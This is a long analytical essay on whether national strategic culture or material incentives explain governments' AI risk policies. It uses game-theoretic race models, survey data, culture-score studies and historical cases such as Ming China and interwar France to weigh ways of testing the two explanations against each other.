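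A state that accepts all this would rather have both sides hold back than race alone, but it will race if it expects its rival to. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma when both sides have these preferences. Joint restraint is then stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but joint racing is also stable because a state that stopped alone would be at its rival's mercy.

Abraham and colleagues identify the point at which one game becomes the other. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Let *A* be the value of reaching AGI first, *B* the value of coming second, and *c* the cost to both countries if either accelerates. Let *x* be the chance, below one half, that a country at the normal pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

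(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If *x* is 0.3 and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, that gain is 2. Both countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 1, but a shared cost of 3 makes joint restraint stable, as in a trust dilemma. In a longer version of the model, the countries also earn money from ordinary AI before AGI arrives, and restraint is easier to sustain if they earn more at the normal pace.

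### When restraint pays

A small example shows how much trust is needed. The numbers are a government's payoffs, and higher is better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, or when *p* is at least two thirds.

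A government that puts the chance at 60% will therefore race, because it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from restraint. It will do so even though it prefers joint restraint to any other outcome and thinks the rival will probably hold back. If the rival reasons the same way, both get 2 instead of the 4 they would have got from joint restraint.

Changing the payoffs changes how much trust is needed. If joint racing is worth only 1, because war or loss of control seems likely, a 50% chance that the other side will hold back is enough. Katzke and Futerman rely on this effect to argue that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But their assumption of a decisive military advantage also makes it worse to be the only one holding back. If restraint alone is worth −2 and the other payoffs keep their original values, the necessary chance rises to 80%. A decisive advantage therefore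 strengthens the case for restraint by making a race more dangerous, but it also makes restraint harder by making it more dangerous to be cheated.

Verification would help by giving each side grounds to raise its estimate of *p* and by reducing the reward for cheating. In the model from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state that breaks an agreement has about an even chance of winning the resulting race if the other side finds out quickly, but a much better chance if it can build a lead in secret.

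It is uncertain whether inspectors could do the job. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike and so closely connected that inspections would expose other secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general, but think a superintelligence project would stand out because of its enormous data centers. They accept that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or use far less computing power.

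### Interests depend on beliefs

The example also illustrates the main objection to material explanations. Suppose two governments have the same chips, the same AI models and the payoffs in the table. One thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will hold back, so it holds back too. The other puts the chance at 50% and races. Their policies differ only because their beliefs about the rival differ. If the second government is more suspicious because of a long history of broken treaties, then strategic culture explains the difference, even though the model was meant to explain policy without it.

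The same objection applies to the payoffs. Johnston's three questions about conflict, adapted to AI, correspond fairly closely to the numbers in the table. A government that sees rivalry as constant will think the other side is unlikely to hold back. One that thinks any gain for the rival is a loss for itself will dread being the only one to hold back. If it also believes that a lead brings security, it may value racing alone at 5 rather than 3. That belief would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the government would race even if it fully trusted the other side to hold back.

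*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a basic model in which joint restraint becomes stable once the chance of catastrophe from building superintelligence passes a threshold. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Serious people disagree about the chance of catastrophe by far more than the gap between these thresholds, and nobody can measure that chance.

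Researchers who use these models largely accept the point. Roussel and colleagues note that states act on how bad they think losing control would be, though their model treats that harm as an objective fact. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way, and list this among the model's limitations. Mueller thinks stability depends more on leaders' beliefs about how close AGI is and what it would do than on the facts. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly attribute an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

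But beliefs can have material causes too. Materialists argue that officials' expectations follow capability and evidence. Officials estimate a rival's strength from its chips, data centers and published models, and they revise the estimate when these change. If beliefs only reflect material conditions, culture adds nothing to the explanation.

Roussel and colleagues offer some support for this. As AI improved in 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. In November of that year, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and by May 2024 ten countries and the EU had agreed to set up a network of safety institutes. Governments with very different histories became more worried at about the same time, as one would expect if they were responding to the same evidence. The trend did not last, even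 though AI kept improving. In 2025 Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. A materialist can answer that the rewards of leading in AI had grown along with the danger, but unless someone measures both, that answer would fit any outcome.

The reply is more convincing for some beliefs than for others. Governments can count chips and test a rival's released models, so their estimates of relative capability should converge. They have much less evidence about a rival's intentions, the chance of losing control of a system that does not yet exist, or the value of being first, so culture can influence those judgments most. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence and would give its owner only limited leverage over a nuclear power. Leopold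 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects it to bring complete dominance. But both men were part of the same American debate, so a single national culture cannot explain why they disagree.

One way to separate the two explanations is to look at how officials respond to new evidence. Suppose the government that put the chance of restraint at 50% receives a clean inspection report, which is three times as likely if the rival is holding back as if it is racing. The government's estimate should rise to 75%, above the two-thirds needed, and a materialist would expect it to stop racing. If its officials instead take the report as proof that the rival is good at hiding things, and their predecessors said the same about earlier weapons, culture is the better explanation. The case for culture would be stronger still if another government with the same capabilities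 changed its mind after receiving the same report.

A government's conduct alone would not show why it kept racing. It might do so because a pause would ruin an important domestic industry, a payoff missing from the table. Researchers would need records of both what officials decided and what they expected the rival to do.

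## Why strategic culture is hard to measure

Researchers can use records of what officials expected to separate culture from incentives only if they agree on what counts as culture. They have never agreed, and their oldest disagreement is over whether the definition should include behavior.

### Is conduct part of culture?

Johnston wants a theory of strategic culture that can be proved wrong. In work from the 1990s, which Gray quotes, he complained that the first generation of scholars had combined thought and action in one concept, then added technology, geography, ideology and past behaviour. Any of these might explain a decision by itself. If they all count as culture, there is no rival explanation to test culture against, and if the decision counts as culture too, the theory fits whatever happens. Johnston therefore excludes conduct from the definition of culture. A researcher first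 identifies the beliefs, then works out which options they favour, and only then looks at what the state did.

Gray replies that people cannot step outside their culture to act. Officials who grew up in a security community bring its habits to everything they do, including things the community would rather not do. Britain's strategic culture, for example, favoured sea power, but Britain sent an enormous army to the continent in the First World War. In Gray's view, culture explains why the role felt so foreign to the British and why they adapted to it in their own way, but not why Britain chose it. Gray calls this treating culture as context, meaning both the surroundings of a decision and the threads that run through it. He compares anyone who tries to separate the threads to a doctor who thinks body and mind are entirely separable.

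Gray accepts that if culture is already part of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, nobody can measure how much it contributed to that behaviour, but he thinks the question itself is mistaken. In his view, scholars of culture are more useful when they interpret what a state's behaviour means than when they predict it. He concedes that early work, including his own, may have looked "perilously tautological", and that it might be better to restrict "culture" to ideas and call the conduct "style". Gray notes that Desch, unlike Johnston, thought the Cold War scholars who did this early work had made predictions clear enough to test, though Desch also considered their theories largely discredited.

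China's rules for AI models show how Gray's definition can lead to circular explanations. Suppose a researcher counts compulsory registration among China's preferred methods of operation and concludes that Chinese strategic culture favours state control. If the researcher then uses that culture to explain why China makes developers register their models, they are explaining the conduct with a culture they inferred from it. No change of policy could disprove the explanation either, because if Beijing dropped registration, the researcher could say that it had deregulated in a distinctively Chinese way.

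Published commentary can come close to inferring a culture from the policy it is supposed to explain. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes the promise in China's main AI plan to serve "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", and finds in the plan a story of national mission that legitimises the use of central state power. But the plan is itself AI policy, so the story would be much better evidence of a culture if it came from documents unrelated to AI.

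Johnston's definition avoids circularity but misses some shared working habits. An official who has spent fifteen years approving online content at China's internet regulator might respond to chatbots by asking developers for a filing and a list of test questions, because that is how the office works. Johnston's three questions about conflict and force would not capture this habit, even though it is old, shared and passed on to new staff. A ranking of options also hides differences of style. The United States and China might both be classed under "regulate" because both have arrangements for testing models before release, but the American review is voluntary and the Chinese one is compulsory.

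Johnston's definition is still the better one for deciding whether culture or incentives explain a policy. Culture in Gray's sense is present in every decision, including those a realist would explain by power, so it can't serve as a rival explanation to incentives. Researchers can still use habits if they look for them in earlier conduct. If the regulator treated websites the same way long before chatbots existed, that would be independent evidence of a habit that a researcher could use to predict the AI rules.

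### Whose beliefs count

Jeannie Johnson's *Strategic Culture: Refining the Theoretical Construct* (2006) reviewed case studies on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, covering states from Israel to North Korea as well as al-Qaeda. She found that without an agreed method, scholars could study almost any level, from one bureaucracy to a whole nation, and call it strategic culture. Her own scheme has three layers: national culture, the security policymaking process, and the habits of each organisation involved. Within national culture, she looks at a country's view of its own identity and role, the values it puts first, the behaviour it considers acceptable, and the beliefs and experiences that shape how it sees the world.

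For AI, researchers would do well to start with the policy process to identify whose beliefs to measure. In China, the internet regulator issued the standards for chatbots, while the Commerce Ministry proposed the export controls. Xi's speeches may be a poor guide to both. In the United States, a study of Pentagon officers would miss the investors and state legislators who have influenced the rules for commercial models. But bargaining between ministries is conduct, so anyone who follows Johnson in counting the policy process as part of strategic culture faces Gray's difficulty again.

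The people whose views a researcher should measure may also disagree with one another. Johnston found three strands of strategic thought in China. Someone who knows that Beijing has proposed export controls can attribute them to the strand that sees conflict everywhere, but could have attributed a treaty to the liberal strand just as easily. To avoid choosing a strand to fit the outcome, a researcher has to show which one the decision-makers held, using evidence from before the decision.

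Public statements may not reveal a country's strategic culture. Scholars distinguish declared culture, the beliefs that leaders profess in public, from operative culture, the beliefs that guide their decisions. Gray and Johnston agree that the two can differ. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, give an unusually close view of how governments produce declared culture. They analysed 22 European strategies, interviewed three people and spent six months observing three committees that were drafting AI strategies. They found that the drafters expressed values deliberately and used rhetoric strategically to address the wider public as well as policymakers. The strategies connect AI with national identity and everyday life, then contrast fear with hope to make action seem urgent.

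An appeal to national values in an official policy document is good evidence of what the drafters thought would persuade people. They presumably thought their readers held those values, and they may have held them too, but the text alone is not enough to establish whether they did. Minutes, private letters and budget decisions are better sources for operative culture, the beliefs that guide decisions. Officials are more likely to hold a belief if they express it both in public and in a closed meeting, where they gain nothing by saying it.

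Researchers also bring their own beliefs. Strategists have long warned against mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as they do. Johnston describes the opposite error, "maximum difference imaging", and thinks relations between the United States and China are especially prone to it. In the American stereotype, the Chinese excel at deception and long-term planning because of a tradition of non-linear thinking, an idea Johnston links to Henry Kissinger's use of the board game Go. The common Chinese stereotype is that Americans seek domination and the Chinese are inherently peaceful.

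Gray is more tolerant of such generalisations, and thinks some stereotyping is unavoidable and can be fairly accurate. He recalls that American soldiers entered the Second World War expecting the German army to be rigid, while British soldiers expected it to be flexible. The British were right, but they had fought the Germans before. Few officials have comparable experience of how a rival government would handle a dangerous AI system. Stereotyping a rival as deceitful could also push two governments in a trust dilemma into a race that neither wanted. One safeguard is to remove country names from texts before scoring them.

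### What AI documents can show

When researchers measure beliefs or policies from documents, their choice of documents can determine the result. For example, a researcher who already knows that the US government prefers light regulation can pick a text about innovation and treat it as evidence of a culture of innovation.

Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for LSE Business Review, reduced this danger by using only the most recent national AI strategy from each of 56 countries. They scored each one on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They measured how far each strategy leaned towards ethics and regulation rather than growth and innovation, and how much it stressed practical delivery. Even with this rule, the American result depends on what counts as a strategy. They used the 2025 Action Plan, but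 say that a narrower set of legislative recommendations from March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map.

When Antoine and Chalmers grouped countries with similar profiles, the groups cut across the usual blocs. The United States was in a group with Bangladesh, Brazil, Italy and Sweden, China was with Estonia, India and Japan, and France and Germany were with Saudi Arabia. The groups reflect declared policy, and most of the eight themes have little to do with catastrophic risk. Antoine and Chalmers also warn against treating strategies as fixed expressions of national identity. The groups make it harder to argue that published strategies reflect three national cultures, one American, one European and one Chinese. But they don't rule out cultural influence on the policies themselves, since governments with different beliefs may borrow the same format and phrases.

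In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied how governments use the word "safety" in official texts from the EU, the United States and China. The texts are mostly from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Guo and Zhang expected to find a different "institutional logic" in each place, an established way of turning a threat into procedures. They expected the EU's to be legal and bureaucratic, the American one to favour markets, and China's to centre on the state and social stability.

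Their program moved a window of 15 terms along each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together more often than chance would predict. For two terms *x* and *y*, the score is

log[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))] / −log *P*(*x*, *y*),

where *P* is the share of windows that contain the term or the pair. A score of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means that they always appear together. Guo and Zhang report these results for the terms most closely associated with "safety", or *anquan* in the Chinese texts:

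| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closest term** | Health | Robustness | Stability |
| **Score** | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| **Windows containing the term** | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| **Windows also containing "safety"** | 715 | 14 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. In their account, the EU means a product that does not harm people's health or rights, the United States means a system that works reliably, and China means a stable society.

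Some of this evidence is thin, judging by the window counts. One occurrence of a term normally falls in 15 successive windows, so the American result comes from a single mention of "robustness" next to "safety". The second-closest American term, "reliability", also appears only once. The Chinese result comes from roughly nine mentions of "stability". Only the European result comes from dozens of mentions, many of them probably there because the AI Act repeatedly lists health, safety and fundamental rights together.

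More text would make the scores more reliable, but they would still describe only the wording of policy. Guo and Zhang take their three logics from earlier scholarship, which partly protects against circularity, but they then confirm the logics with the same policies the logics are supposed to explain. They acknowledge that enforcement may differ from the text. They also argue that governments regulating different objects cannot be competing over a single asset, as realists suppose they are. But two governments can define safety differently and still compete for chips and military advantage. Later documents would provide a better test. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so a lasting American logic should still be visible in the orders and plans that replaced that order.

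Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) study culture more directly in *How national narratives drive AI policy*. They use "national narratives" to mean collective stories, rooted in history, about a people's identity and the government's role in developing technology. From case studies of pairs drawn from the United States, China and the EU, they argue that these narratives, as well as economic interests, produce different AI policies and make cooperation harder.

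Such a narrative would count as culture if researchers found it in sources older than the policy, such as schoolbooks or debates about earlier technologies, but one taken from an AI plan would be part of the policy itself. Even a narrative from older sources would be broader than strategic culture, because a story about the government's role in technology need not involve rivals or force. Yang and colleagues would ideally like policymakers to understand one another's narratives, but their practical advice is to cooperate in narrow technical areas where all sides have the same needs, which would make sense even to someone who thought only incentives mattered.

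### Culture scores and AI readiness

Other researchers use ready-made culture scores instead of documents. The best known come from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who began with surveys of IBM employees. Each country has a score from 0 to 100 on six dimensions, such as individualism, acceptance of unequal power, and discomfort with uncertainty.

*The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores with an index of government AI readiness for 61 countries. The consultancy Oxford Insights compiles the index from 40 indicators of how well prepared a government is to use AI in public services. Readiness was higher in more individualistic countries (a correlation of 0.55) and in those with a longer-term outlook (0.47). It was lower where people accept unequal power more readily (−0.38) or are less comfortable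 with uncertainty (−0.31). In a model with all six dimensions, only individualism and long-term outlook remained statistically significant. Together the six accounted for about 55% of the variation in readiness between countries.

The model contains no measure of income, which is a serious omission. Rich countries tend to be more individualistic and can also afford better data, infrastructure and training. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. The correlation between individualism and readiness that remains after allowing for income is

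(*r*<sub>CR</sub> − *r*<sub>CI</sub>*r*<sub>RI</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>CI</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>RI</sub>²)],

where C is the culture score, R is readiness and I is income. Suppose, purely for illustration, that income has a correlation of 0.7 with individualism and 0.8 with readiness. Their product, 0.56, is slightly more than the 0.55 that Komatsu and colleagues found, so the remaining correlation is about −0.02. The cultural effect would have vanished. Nobody can tell from the published model whether this happens with the real figures.

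The Queensland University of Technology web page *The hidden driver of AI success* summarises a 2025 study of 33 countries by James Denford, Gregory Dawson and Kevin Desouza in *Government Information Quarterly*. The study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome. Half of Hofstede's dimensions mattered only in combination with others, and several different combinations went with high or low readiness. If each of the six dimensions is either high or low, there are 64 possible combinations, nearly twice the number of countries. Many combinations must therefore have no country, and others may have only one or two, which makes it easy to mistake a country's peculiarities for a cultural pattern.

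Denford and colleagues found that culture predicts a country's AI readiness much better than it predicts its national AI plan. They think these plans owe a good deal to imitation, political cycles and international comparisons. Plans are closer to policy than readiness is, so this result counts somewhat against explaining AI policy by national culture.

Both studies measure national culture as Hofstede defines it, but not strategic culture. His dimensions do not cover rivals or the use of force. Nor does either study measure AI risk policy. A government can be good at using AI in tax offices and hospitals and have no rules for frontier models. A materialist would even count AI readiness as a cause of such policy, since it includes the strength of a country's technology sector and infrastructure.

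### What opinion surveys can show

Researchers use surveys to ask people directly about their beliefs. In September 2026, the research company Public First polled people in six countries for Politico about stopping AI development and the chance that AI would destroy humanity. The poll had more than 2,000 respondents in each country and a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian news report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk of human extinction. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from the Romanian outlet Digi24.

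These differences do not match the countries' policies. Germany, where the EU's AI Act applies, had the least support for a pause, while Britain, which has no general AI law, had the most. Opinion also varied more inside the United States than between the six countries. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) puts support for a pause at 48% among all Americans, 44% among those on the right and 58% among those on the left, grouped by their 2024 presidential vote. This 14-point gap is more than twice as wide as the one between Germany and Britain. Bloomfield's idea of competing subcultures fits these results better than a single national culture does, although party loyalty may explain the American gap just as well.

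One question in the poll came close to measuring strategic culture. Irtafax reports that almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not let other countries get ahead in AI, even if keeping the lead meant taking risks. Digi24 reports that in several of the countries, most people accepted falling behind if it made AI development safer. But the respondents were ordinary voters, and Snyder's concept was about professional strategists.

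Public attitudes can also change too quickly to count as culture in Gray's sense. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) covers 37 countries. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by nine percentage points in Sweden in a year and by eight in Poland. Among Americans under 35, it rose from 40% to 55% in two years. A researcher looking for culture would need answers that last much longer, or a stable attitude underlying the changing answers.

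The wording of a question also matters. Pew found that Israel was the only one of the 37 countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Within a week, Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of American opinion to see how much differences in wording matter. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey, and the share with a positive view falls. Yet all five surveys found more negative than positive views. Comparisons between countries are therefore safest when everyone answers the same question, and whether views lean positive or negative is more informative than the exact percentages.

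Some survey differences that look cultural may reflect wealth. A second Pew report, *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), found that a median of 55% in rich countries expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 36% in middle-income countries. Fears about jobs and inequality generally rose with income per person. General concern about AI was much less closely related to income, so culture may explain more of it. People in poorer countries were also more likely to be unsure about jobs or to have heard nothing about AI, which isn't evidence of optimism.

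GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a similar divide in a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. These four optimistic countries have very different histories, but many people in them may expect AI to bring growth and opportunity.

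Such surveys measure public attitudes, which are neither strategic culture nor policy. Those attitudes can also support a material explanation, because politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to follow public opinion. But public opinion is only loosely linked to policy. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, in each of which most people wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI. Support was above 80% in Britain, where ministers have since put a bill for a central AI authority on hold, and about 60% in Italy, where the AI Act applies.

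### Incentives need measuring too

Materialists often criticise cultural explanations as circular, but their own explanations can be circular too. An observer might see a government racing to develop AI, conclude that it had more to gain from racing, and then use that gain to explain why it raced.

The trust dilemma shows why conduct reveals so little. Take the earlier payoffs again (4 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing, 0 for holding back alone), but let the value of racing alone vary. Call it *T*, and let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. The government will race if

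*Tp* + 2(1 − *p*) > 4*p*.

With *T* at 3 and *p* at 50%, racing yields 2.5 on average and restraint yields 2. With *T* at 4 and *p* at 80%, racing yields 3.6 and restraint yields 3.2. The government races in both cases, in the first because it distrusts its rival, and in the second because it values a lead more highly, even though it trusts the rival. Someone who sees only the decision cannot tell which case applies, or whether the difference between the cases comes from culture, intelligence reports or the prospect of profit.

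Researchers therefore have to measure incentives before the decision, without using the decision as evidence of them. Each main incentive has at least one possible measure, though no measure is perfect.

| Incentive | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Position in the race** | Results of each country's best models on the same tests | Developers may have stronger models that they have not released |
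| **Who pays for a rule** | Number and revenue of domestic companies it covers | Domestic customers may end up paying for rules on foreign companies |
| **Access to chips** | Share of advanced chips that come from one foreign supplier | Stockpiles and smuggling can hide the true supply |
| **Revenue** | Jobs, profits and taxes from the AI industry | Officials may care more about future gains, which are hard to estimate |
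| **Votes** | Polls on whether AI would change how people vote | People may not vote as they predict |

Even with a good measure of incentives, researchers must decide whose incentives to count. The president, the Commerce Department and an AI company may all gain from a shorter review of new models, but for different reasons. The president may want votes or a lead over China, while the company wants to release its model sooner. A national total would hide these differences, just as a national average of opinion hides subcultures.

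Officials also respond to the gains they expect, which may differ from the gains an economist calculates later. For example, a minister may protect an industry because a lobbyist exaggerated how many jobs were at stake. A briefing paper from the time would then be a better measure of the minister's incentive than the actual number of jobs. But the paper records a belief, and the researcher must still ask whether evidence or culture shaped that belief.

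Experiments can vary an incentive deliberately. The survey that Social Europe describes gave people scenarios in which AI had different effects at work. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared and companies made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left generally wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum. This shows that expected gains and losses affect what voters want, independently of anything a government has done. It doesn't show that ministers respond in the same way, and workplace rules are very different from safeguards against losing control of a frontier model.

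### What a sound measure needs

A measure of strategic culture or of incentives should meet these conditions:

- It names the people whose beliefs or gains it covers, and shows that they had a say in the decision.
- Its evidence predates the decision and comes from outside the policy under study.
- The researcher fixes the rules for choosing and scoring sources before looking at the outcome, and the scorers do not know which country they are reading about.
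- It compares public statements with private records or costly choices wherever these exist.
- It reports disagreement inside a country as well as the average.
- A measure of culture shows that a belief has lasted for years and survived changes in circumstances, while a measure of incentives records the gains and losses that officials expected at the time.
- The outcome is an actual AI risk policy, such as a binding rule, a budget or a penalty, rather than general readiness to use AI.

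## How the two explanations can be tested against each other

Even good measures of culture and incentives can't show which explanation is right if both predict the same policy. Suppose a government's strategists have distrusted a neighbour for a century, and that neighbour is now only a few months behind in AI. Strategic culture and material incentives both predict that the government will race, so if it does, the case won't show which cause was at work.

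Twomey (2008), in *Lacunae in the Study of Culture in International Security*, finds this problem in much of the research on strategic culture. Scholars have traced a Soviet preference for striking first to a history of frequent invasion. But the United States, with a very different history, came to favour preventive war after a single attack in 2001, and other scholars see a similar preference in China. If all three countries share the preference, there is little need to explain each case by a separate national culture. Japan's reluctance to use force during the Cold War is often cited as evidence of a pacifist culture, but realists would expect similar restraint from an island allied with a superpower.

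### Four kinds of weak case

In *Culture Clash* (1998), Desch asked whether cultural theories of security policy could replace realism or only supplement it. He argued that to replace it, they would have to do better than realism in hard cases, where a cultural theory is least likely to succeed. He thought their proponents had mostly studied cases that could not show this.

Some cases, including some humanitarian interventions, are easy tests of the cultural explanation because no strong interest conflicts with acting on cultural beliefs. In 1860 France sent 6,000 troops to Syria after massacres of Maronite Christians, whom it had long claimed to protect. A sense of duty to fellow Christians explains the expedition well, but the other great powers had agreed to it, so France risked little by acting on its beliefs. The massacres of Armenians in the 1890s were a harder test. The public in Britain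 and France demanded action, but Germany and Russia were opposed, and the British and French governments never went beyond threats.

In some cases culture and realism predict the same conduct, which was Desch's objection to Johnston's work on China. Sometimes specialists disagree about how to read the evidence, as they do over Elizabeth Kier's study of the French army between the world wars. It can also be too early to tell which explanation is right, as Desch said of Germany and Japan, which had kept their cautious security policies in the few years since the Cold War ended.

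*Isms and Schisms* (Duffield, Farrell et al., 1999) continued the argument in an exchange of letters. Duffield accused Desch of a double standard for not testing realism against hard cases too. He argued that an easy case for culture is a hard one for realism, so culture's success there is also a failure for realism. This is true only if the two theories predict different outcomes. Realism predicted very little about Syria, since Desch himself thought it applied mainly where a state's security or economic interests were at stake.

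Duffield's reply on Germany and Japan is stronger. Prominent realists had expected since 1990 that both would seek nuclear weapons. Neither had done so by 1999, and Duffield asked how long everyone would have to wait before the case counted as evidence. Neither country has nuclear weapons in 2026, so it is hard to still call the case premature. But both have had American protection throughout, and a realist can argue that this removed much of their reason to arm. If so, both theories predict the same restraint, and the case can't distinguish between them.

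Desch conceded that culture may explain more than realism when policy lags behind a shift in power, when a state acts against what its position requires, or when its position does not favour any one policy. Duffield thought these situations so common that researchers might do better to start with culture. The last situation often arises with frontier AI.

Farrell (1999) wanted to stop looking for decisive cases and instead compare realism and culturalism as rival research programmes. That would be fairer to both, since no single case is likely to be decisive. But a programme's record consists of individual cases, and even a large number of cases that fit both theories would not help us choose between them.

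### Johnston on Ming China

In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Johnston asked whether China had a single, lasting strategic culture and, if so, how much it influenced policy. He started with the Seven Military Classics, which include Sunzi's *Art of War* and were the basis of China's military examinations from the eleventh century. He mapped the causal claims in each text, studied its symbolic language, and checked whether all the texts ranked strategies in the same order. He then used similar methods on Ming officials' policy papers about the Mongols, and compared the officials' preferences with what the dynasty did between 1368 and 1644.

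Johnston found that Confucian ideas served mainly to justify decisions, despite the tradition's reputation for treating war as a last resort. The underlying view, which he called *parabellum* after the Latin maxim "if you want peace, prepare for war", was that conflict is constant and usually zero-sum, and that force is effective. The texts recommended attack over other strategies, and Ming officials generally preferred it too. When officials advised restraint, Johnston attributed this to an unfavourable military balance.

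A realist would also expect a state to attack when strong and hold back when weak, so the Ming case cannot by itself show which theory is right. Johnston answers that this behavior is itself rooted in ideas, and that very different societies may share it because their cultures are similar. He may be right, but to show it, someone would have to find a period when Chinese officials stopped believing the classics while the Mongol threat stayed the same, or a state in similar danger whose tradition taught the opposite.

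The measurements also have problems. Johnston classes attacks on Mongols who were raiding inside Ming territory as offensive, though many people would call them defence. He treats military weakness as external to culture, but it may have been partly cultural if officials who looked down on soldiers kept the army weak. Researchers still disagree even about what the classics mean. *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (Stevens, 2026) reads them as strategically defensive and tactically offensive. Predictions based on such a culture might differ from realism's, but researchers would first have to agree on this reading.

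### Kier on interwar France

Kier's *Imagining War* starts from the French army's firm commitment to defence by the late 1930s, which a common theory of armed forces does not predict. According to this theory, armies prefer offensive doctrines because these bring them larger budgets and more independence from civilians. The French army had the money for an offensive doctrine, and it distrusted the politicians of the Third Republic.

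The slaughter at Verdun is usually said to have taught French officers not to attack, but it can't by itself explain why the army later dropped its offensive plans. Kier points out that many leading generals still favoured the offensive in the 1920s, after Verdun, when official war plans called for strikes deep into Germany.

Kier attributes the French army's defensive plans to domestic politics and the army's own culture. The French left feared that a professional army would serve its conservative opponents, and in 1928 it helped cut conscription to one year. The army resisted the change. Its officers believed that only men with years of service could carry out an attack, so once they had to rely on short-term conscripts, they saw no choice but to plan for defence. An army with other beliefs might have trained the same conscripts to attack.

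This is better evidence than the Ming case, because the predictions differ and the events come in the right order. Twomey counts it as a strong "three-cornered" test, in which a researcher compares two theories with each other as well as with the evidence. He also counts Jeffrey Legro's work on why armed forces in the Second World War avoided some forms of fighting, such as chemical warfare, but not others.

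Porch disputes Kier's interpretation in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, blaming the defeat on the failure to carry out French and British doctrines effectively rather than on the doctrines themselves. But Kier could be wrong about the cause of the defeat and still be right about why the French army chose to defend. A realist could object more directly that a country weaker than Germany had good reason to stay behind fortifications until its allies could help.

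The French case also supports a narrower idea than national strategic culture, which is that a single organisation's culture can shape policy. Twomey argues that an army can impose one set of beliefs through training, promotion and exclusion, whereas a nation has many competing traditions that leaders can choose from. He examined China's nuclear strategy and its policy towards North Korea, and found that none of the several deeply held cultural themes that might plausibly have shaped them had done so in any meaningful way. He considers both policies easy tests for strategic culture, which it failed. For AI, this suggests that researchers will get clearer results from studying a single ministry or company than a whole nation.

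### What each design holds constant

Researchers can separate the two explanations by holding one possible cause constant while the other varies. Following a single country for a few years holds its history, geography and probably its strategic culture constant, so a change of policy during that time must have another cause. If the incentives change sharply and the policy does not, culture becomes more plausible, although legislatures can be slow for reasons unrelated to culture. The main difficulty is that several incentives may change together. A country might hold an election, lose its lead in AI and suffer a serious accident within six months.

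One test is to compare countries with about the same wealth, AI industry and alliances but different strategic cultures. Since their material incentives are roughly the same, a difference in policy is evidence for culture. This works best for middle powers. It is much less useful for the United States and China, because no third country resembles either of them closely enough.

Researchers can also compare countries that have very little in common except one incentive, such as a rival that has just acquired a new weapon. If their governments all respond in the same way, their cultural differences probably mattered little. But the governments may have copied one another, so researchers must check whether each had its own reasons.

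Process tracing examines a single decision for the steps that each explanation predicts. Because it concerns one government at one time, differences between countries cannot distort the result. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, distinguishes several tests for such evidence. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing does not prove it. Passing a "smoking-gun test" strongly confirms a hypothesis, though failing does not refute it.

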